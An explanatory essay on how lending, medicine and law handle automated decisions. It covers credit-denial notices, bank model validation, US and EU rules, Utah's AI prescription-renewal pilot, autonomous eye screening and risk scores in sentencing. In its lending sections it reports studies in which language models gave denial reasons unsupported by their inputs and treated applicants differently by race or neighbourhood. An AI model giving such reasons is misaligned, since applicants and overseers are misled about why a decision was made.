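Lenders have made unsupervised decisions for decades. In 1997 a US bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on examining credit scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents that regulators withdrew in April 2026. Three controls have substituted for case-by-case human review: lenders must tell refused applicants why, banks validate their models, and discrimination law has let people challenge models that exclude one group more than another. These controls suit a scoring model with a fixed list of factors but fit language models poorly, and US regulators weakened two of them in 2026.

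### What a refusal notice must say

A US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and a refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons. These requirements come from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets them in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even if it looks odd. If a model marks people down for driving an old car, the lender has to list "age of automobile" in the notice.

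A notice can therefore reveal an implicit assumption, but only to an applicant the assumption has already harmed. It can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If software rejects an application before a loan officer sees it, the lender must give reasons from the factors the software used and can't substitute an officer's later justification.

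For a simple scoring model, the lender can find the reasons by subtraction. The model described earlier adds 5 points for each year in the current job, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and has a cutoff of 560. An applicant with four years in the job and two missed payments scores 540.

| | Points for years in job | Points for missed payments | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | −80 | 540 |
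| Typical applicant just above the cutoff | 10 | −40 | 570 |
| Very strong applicant | 60 | 0 | 660 |

The applicant falls short of someone who barely passed only on missed payments. If the comparison is with the very strong applicant, their four years in a job also seem like a reason for refusal. The CFPB accepts comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with the average of all applicants, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results.

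More complex models need another step, because one factor's effect can depend on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method that a US bank has proposed. The method starts from an approved reference applicant, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and repeats this in every possible order. Each factor's contribution, called its Shapley value, is its average effect across these orders. The notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

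In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each have a separate effect:

| Factor | Contribution under the method | Improvement if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
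| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit agency had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the applicant wouldn't know from the notice to check that entry, although correcting it would help most. Ranking factors by the last column can also miss important ones. If a model applies a single penalty when either or both of two problems are present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so both would appear harmless.

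### What the EU requires a lender to explain

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires more than a list of factors. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". However, the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

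The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the result, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the outcome. For the applicant who scored 540, the lender could say that one missed payment instead of two would have raised the score to 580, above the cutoff. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, such an explanation could reveal the factor that the American notice left out.

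A company can't refuse to give any explanation by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. After the SCHUFA judgment, the applicant's right to an explanation can apply to a credit agency's score as well as to the lender's refusal.

### When a language model gives the reasons

A language model has no table of points from which a lender can take the reasons for a decision. The lender can ask the model for reasons, but the answer may leave out a factor that changed the decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found. It may also cite a factor the model had no information about.

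Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each model every application twice, keeping the borrower's finances the same but changing the neighbourhood data. One version used the minority share and relative income of the application's actual neighbourhood, and the other used those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. If a model denied the loan, it had to choose its reasons from nine standard codes.

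A model adapted for finance sometimes denied both an application from a Black neighbourhood in Georgia and the white-neighbourhood version of it. In these cases, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the original applications and 45.9% of the white-neighbourhood versions. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so this reason had no basis in either version. Another model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the white-neighbourhood versions. An audit of approval rates would have missed this difference, and applicants can't correct or dispute a reason listed as "other".

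The models' codes also had little in common with the reasons the real lenders had recorded. The average match was between 0.21 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Lenders can be wrong too, but the law requires the reasons behind the actual decision, and these models gave plausible reasons instead.

It is safer to let a conventional model make the credit decision and use the language model only to write the letter explaining it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a credit model's refusal. The letter gave the main reason as the applicant's request for 48 months to repay, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. A checker could compare each statement in the letter with the credit model's feature contributions, and in this case they all matched. A lender would need to run that check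 on every letter, since one accurate letter is little evidence that others will be accurate.

### How banks validate a model

Banks also examine models before and during use. The guidance that US regulators issued in 2011 divided validation into three activities, which people independent of the model's developers were supposed to carry out or review:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. A validator might ask why "repaid within two years" stands for creditworthiness.
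- **Outcomes analysis:** whether predictions match results. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default and 9% defaulted, the bank needs to know why.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as applicants, products and the economy change.

This is close to the testing the restriction would require, and it covers the target, the proxy and the population better than a New York hiring audit does. But it was never a legal condition for automating decisions, and it now has less force. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind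 previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, 2026). Conventional machine-learning models remain covered, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. The agencies therefore give banks guidance on validating a credit scorecard, but none on validating a language model that makes the same decision. Novelty is a reason to write different tests rather than to have none, yet according to Protiviti, the agencies have promised only to ask for information about AI models. A bank using an excluded model would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

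Agarwal and colleagues report that mortgage lenders must also document and oversee their AI systems under frameworks from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders. They add that these frameworks focus on outcomes, so the shift in Mistral-7B's reasons might go unnoticed.

### Repayment outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes analysis has a gap in lending because a lender does not observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. This differs from the problem in child welfare, where past decisions changed the outcomes in the records.

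Suppose 1,000 people without a credit history applied to a lender in the past. Loan officers approved 200 of them after looking at payslips, which nobody entered in the data:

| Applicants without a credit history | Number | Defaults if all received loans | Does the lender know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 10 (5%) | Yes |
| Refused | 800 | 160 (20%) | No |
| All | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | No |

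A new model, trained on the 200 loans, predicts a 5% risk of default for everyone in this group. The lender tests it on those loans and finds the prediction exactly right. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 10%. The test implies a profit of $500 a loan, but lending to all 1,000 applicants would lose $700,000.

The error can also go the other way. If only 4% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender would be turning away 768 people who would have repaid. It couldn't discover this from any test on its own loans, because a group it wrongly excludes can't build the repayment record that would show the mistake.

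The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the lender would normally refuse. If the lender approves 100 of the 800 and 20 default, it can estimate that between about 12% and 28% of the refused group would default (a 95% confidence interval). For all 1,000 applicants, the range is roughly 11% to 23%, which is above the break-even rate. The lender loses $100,000 on the experiment, and 20 borrowers have a default on their records that they would otherwise have avoided. Smaller loans would limit the damage, but people who repay a $500 loan may still default on a $10,000 one.

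Data from other lenders costs less. A credit agency might know that 300 of the refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and that 36 of them defaulted. Even if those loans were comparable, nobody lent to the other 500 refused applicants, who are probably riskier. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants could still be anywhere from 4.6% to 54.6%.

Without new data, the lender can only calculate bounds, as in the child welfare example. The default rate for all 1,000 applicants lies between 1% and 81%. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are between one and four times as risky as approved ones, the range narrows to between 5% and 17%. That range still includes the break-even rate, so the lender shouldn't use this test to justify automatic approval. Calculating bounds costs almost nothing and is mainly useful for stopping a lender from treating the original 5% as established.

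### Language models as underwriters

The strongest experiment on language models in lending is by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They sampled 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each by labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

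The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and charged them 0.35 percentage points more interest. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have the same effect on approval. The gaps were larger for people with weaker credit. At a score of 654, a Black borrower with an average loan of $334,000 would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

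All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Lenders wouldn't normally tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested less direct signals of race on GPT-4 Turbo. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points. Changing an applicant's city from the least Black in the state to the most Black raised rates by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on approvals.

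The researchers then checked the model's advice against 1,000 real loans with known repayment records. When the model wasn't told borrowers' race, its suggested rates predicted late payment better than the lenders' own rates did, but they didn't significantly improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for credit scores. Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind, so the model's extra charge for disclosed race had no apparent basis in risk. But every loan in this check had been approved, so the check can't show how the model would judge people lenders turn away.

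These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no gap in mortgage decisions when they changed only the names, although the models still represented racial associations internally. Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 name audit found no significant difference in lending after correction.

Agarwal and colleagues did find large gaps by neighbourhood. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods, compared with 34.0% from mostly white ones. Three of the four models had significant gaps in most of the comparisons by state and group. A lender might see smaller gaps, because the prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright and left out credit scores, giving the models little other information to use. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and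 lenders had denied all the applications used in the study. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a test using names can miss bias by location than of how large that bias would be in practice.

### The federal rule on disparate impact

A lending model has a disparate impact if it applies the same rules to everyone but excludes one group disproportionately. In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that differences in observable risk factors, such as credit scores, explain most of the racial gap in denials. That finding wouldn't settle a disparate-impact claim, which also depends on whether the lender could have met the same business need while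 excluding fewer people.

Regulation B used to recognise disparate-impact claims through its "effects test". On April 22, 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability" (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The CFPB's official notice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and adopted it unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

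Lenders still can't discriminate intentionally, including by choosing a factor because it stands in for race. Applicants can also still bring disparate-impact claims under state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). But an applicant for a car loan or credit card may now have no federal claim against a model that excludes a group without anyone intending it, which is how most implicit assumptions would do harm. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) leaves open the possibility that courts will reject the CFPB's reading of the statute.

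### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The effects test gave lenders a reason to look for alternatives, because many different models can predict default about equally well and still approve different people. A lender can train dozens of versions, dropping or combining factors, and compare them on data that none of them has seen. Suppose it finds these three:

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Selection-rate ratio | Estimated default rate |
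|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in use now | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 4.0% |
| B, without time at current address | 59% | 48% | 0.81 | 4.1% |
| C, with fewer factors | 58% | 54% | 0.93 | 5.5% |

If the lender decided beforehand to accept a default rate up to 0.2 points higher, B is a less discriminatory alternative and C is not. Without a limit set in advance, the lender could reject B over a difference too small to matter.

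For a language model, the alternatives include different prompts. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision, the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Approvals for white applicants didn't change significantly. A prompt that mentioned fair-lending law closed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The researchers didn't test whether recommendations made with the "use no bias" prompt predicted repayment as well as those from the other prompts.

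A lender can't assume that a prompt that narrows the gap in one model will narrow it in another. When Agarwal and colleagues told their models to ignore the neighbourhood, Llama-3.1-8B's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. Mistral-7B's gap was only 0.6 points with no instruction, so changing the model reduced the gap more than any prompt did. However, Mistral was also the model that often gave "other" as its reason.

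Missing outcomes make it harder to search for a fairer model. Model B looks fairer because it approves Black applicants whom A refuses, but the lender has no repayment records for people it has always refused. The estimated 4.1% default rate for B is therefore least reliable for the applicants who would benefit from the change. A lender that can afford a limited number of random approvals could lend to a random sample of the applicants whom B accepts and A rejects.

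## Medicine: reducing human review in stages

Utah has the closest example of a rule that keeps people in charge until an AI system has been tested. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic, a New York health technology company, decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. At first, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and later phases reduce those checks. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials describe the pilot as the first US programme in which AI can legally take part in such decisions.

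### Which prescriptions the AI can renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up their latest prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

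The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, along with vitamins and other over-the-counter products. It excludes controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant.

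Several doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before the launch and had some drugs removed, but it still included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the AI office proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for other drugs. For example, the software would have to ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, and those patients would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that by July the list no longer included a drug for irregular heartbeats.

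### Three phases without a pass mark

News reports describe the phases differently. In one account, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and in another they check only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement contradicts both:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 in total | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
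| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase two is already unsupervised use, because the prescription goes out before a doctor has examined the case. The pharmacist knows that an AI system approved it and can refer it back, but only if they notice a problem. If a doctor finds a mistake a week later, the patient may already have been taking the wrong tablets.

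The agreement names three measures for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy successfully. It doesn't set a passing score for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but doesn't define the term. The state could therefore accept or reject 91% physician agreement as consistent safety without contradicting anything it had written.

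Another Utah pilot has numerical standards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. 250 reviews may be too few to establish a rate that high, but a company that falls short can't argue afterwards that its result was good enough.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one physician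 found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Scaled to 1,000 cases, the results are:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither agreed | 22 |
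| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The real number of cases was much smaller. Neither report of the results includes the exact number, but the pilot was still in phase one months later, and that phase covers 250 patients. Unless the state extended the phase, the results come from at most 250 people. There may have been more cases than patients, because Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return to renew a second or third drug.

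The 91% figure is more informative than the 97% because the second physician saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair double check would also have sent the second physician some of the renewals the first had approved. If the second had questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. Neither figure would meet the 98% standard in the other Utah pilot, though that pilot may count disagreements differently.

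Doctronic wants to reach the later phases, and its own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. They were checking decisions the AI had already made, which makes anchoring likely. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI system also doesn't show how patients fared. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office thought safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later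 phases.

Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases the AI had referred too cautiously. The state's AI office isn't in a hurry for this. If the company makes this change, the AI will start approving cases that it used to send to a doctor, and the phase-one results won't show how well it handles them. The agreement allows updates but doesn't restart the 250-patient count after an update.

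### The assumption that an old prescription is still right

Automatic prescription renewal assumes that a drug that was right for a patient six months ago is still right today. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that "just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now." He said patients' circumstances have often changed in the meantime.

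The pharmacy database can't settle this, because it records only which drugs a patient collected. A full medical record would also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes from recent hospital visits. Suppose a woman's kidneys have weakened since her last appointment without her knowing. The database shows that she has collected her metformin every month, she tells the chatbot that nothing has changed, and the AI recommends renewal. A physician who sees only the same answers and database may well agree, and the case then counts as evidence that the AI is safe.

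The AI office considered three remedies in its May memo. It could require access to the patient's medical record or a free telehealth appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these but let them decline, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose to encourage patients. A requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, though only some of them had trouble getting a renewal.

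Conventional renewals are often no better informed than the AI's. According to the memo, busy clinics approve many requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records. These are good reasons not to demand perfection from the AI. But the office admits that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

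Its case for the second option also relies partly on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one, and that argument no longer applies in phase two. An agreement that reduces human review in stages could require access to medical records before it removes the doctor, even if not at the start.

### The demand for suspension and the state's reply

In a letter of April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without that judgment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

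The state refused the next day. Officials said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The reply was a reasonable defence of phase one, since patients were getting at least the human review that the board wanted. It was a weaker defence of what comes next, because the board objected to renewals without a clinician's judgment and the agreement would introduce them once phase one ends. The promise to stop if the pilot misses its benchmarks is also hard to rely on, because those benchmarks have no pass marks.

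Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, took a position between the two in a March 2026 commentary. Mello credited the pilot's safeguards and thought it deserved serious analysis because it might help people who struggle to get renewals, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Mello has also said most of the drugs on the list are low risk.

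The commentary raised several objections:

- **Evidence before launch.** Little information was available on how well the system performed. Doctronic's proposal cited a study by its own scientists, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.
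- **Evidence after launch.** The state had no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).
- **Liability.** Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for harm.
- **Lost appointments.** Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may find other health problems when they do.

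The state has since addressed some of these problems. It published the five-month results, began an independent review and proposed that Doctronic delete a clause saying Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also put Mello on its healthcare AI advisory group, according to slides from the State of Utah. The lack of evidence before launch is harder to fix, because patients have already been the test subjects. The main argument for starting with full review in phase one is that it limits the danger to them.

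### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, although the company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to fully automate renewals soon. The agreement's 12-month term, counted from the last signature, ended on October 24, 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 more months.

Utah has meanwhile approved riskier uses. In October it added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and this time the state has arranged outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company's AI will write initial prescriptions, including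 for acne (ABC News, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one use leads quickly to much wider ones. Good results on renewals would be weak evidence that an AI system can safely write first prescriptions, which require a diagnosis and a choice of drug that a clinician has already made by the time of a renewal.

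### Eye screening: the trial comes first

The older route to autonomous use is a trial with a fixed design and pass marks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

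Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. An independent reading centre determined who had retinopathy, using more detailed images than the software received.

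| | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the software referred) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the software cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software passed on both measures, though the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% pass mark, so the true figure could be slightly lower. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the independent reading centre limited how much this could affect the results. Utah's pilot has no such independent check. Its physicians work for the company whose AI is being tested, and they judged renewals from the information the AI had gathered.

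Performance in practice depends on who comes for screening. About a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease. If only 50 of 1,000 patients at an ordinary clinic had it, software with the same accuracy would correctly refer 44, miss six, and raise 88 false alarms. A specialist would see the patients with false alarms and could correct the errors, but the six missed patients would go home for a year without a doctor looking at their images.

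Later results were mixed. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) compared a European version of IDx-DR with specialists in a Dutch diabetes programme. The device's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another, with a specificity of about 85% under both. So the measured accuracy of even an authorised type of device depends on how disease is defined. Lee and colleagues (2021) tested seven other algorithms on images from US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%, which is a reason to test each product separately.

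Autonomous screening can also reach people who would otherwise not be screened. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% in the second. Requiring a specialist to read every image would have removed some of that benefit.

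A fixed trial suits a device that performs one task and doesn't change. It is harder to use for a chatbot that holds a different conversation with each patient and may get a new model every few months. Staged release can find problems that only appear in real use, but it can't replace checking the AI's decisions against better information than the AI had. Utah could have done both, for example by running the AI on a few hundred past renewal requests and checking its decisions against full medical records before it accepted any patients.

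### When US law treats advice as a device

Much medical software never needs a trial like the one for eye screening, because Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. The law firm Covington lists the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
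3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The eye-screening software fails the first condition because it analyses images. For much other software, the fourth condition matters most. A program that suggests a drug can be exempt if it shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, but it is a device if the doctor has to take the suggestion on trust.

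On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. In the 2022 version, the agency expected software to offer several options. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one is appropriate. The FDA will also tolerate some risk scores, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*.

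The revised guidance puts automation bias and urgent decisions under the fourth condition. Software that calls for a response within 24 hours, for example, may still count as a device, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review its reasoning. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aerospace article to support its concern about automation bias. Dratsch's mammogram study, which is newer and more relevant, found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

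That study also points to a weakness in the exemption, which depends on what the software is meant to let a doctor do and doesn't require the developer to show that doctors catch the software's mistakes. Language models make the condition harder to apply, because a doctor could check every fact in a model's explanation without reviewing the real basis for its recommendation.

An AI system that sends a renewal straight to a pharmacy seems to fail the third condition, because it isn't advising a health professional. Doctronic's executives regard its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's agreement waives only state rules and leaves the company responsible for any federal permits. The January guidance doesn't mention AI, and Covington lists AI-generated renewals among the questions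 the guidance leaves open.

In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, so no generative system had FDA approval to treat patients without a clinician. Utah has agreed to let some systems do this in later phases of its pilots, but in the best-documented pilot a doctor was still approving every prescription renewal in about August.

### Coverage denials

An insurer can also decide what treatment a patient gets by refusing to pay for it. Several states now require a clinician to make that decision. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, leaving those decisions to physicians and other qualified health professionals. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to review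 each denial individually since July 2026. Insurers can still automate approvals, which makes sense because patients rarely need protection from them.

Much of the evidence behind these laws concerns the speed of review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software that didn't use AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster.

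A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that automation caused the increase.

Appeal results are limited evidence of how often insurers wrongly deny care. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers overturned 81.7% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023. But patients appealed only 11.7% of denials, probably the ones they had the best chance of winning, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower. To measure that share, a regulator would need to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

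A clinician did make the decision in the Cigna cases, at least formally, so laws like California's will protect patients only if regulators also check how long the clinician spent on each case and what they read.

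## Law: risk scores, judges and arbitrators

Courts and arbitrators can use software to produce scores that inform detention or sentencing, to help a judge research or draft, or to propose the decision itself. A judge or arbitrator normally still signs the result, as Cigna's doctors signed its rejections, but the signature doesn't show how much of the decision they made themselves.

### A sentence based partly on a secret score

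Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The software rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed. He couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the developer treated its method as a trade secret, and he also objected that the software took his sex into account.

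In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had considered a COMPAS risk score. The court held that judges may consider a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that scores describe groups of similar offenders, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies questioned whether it rated minority offenders too harshly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

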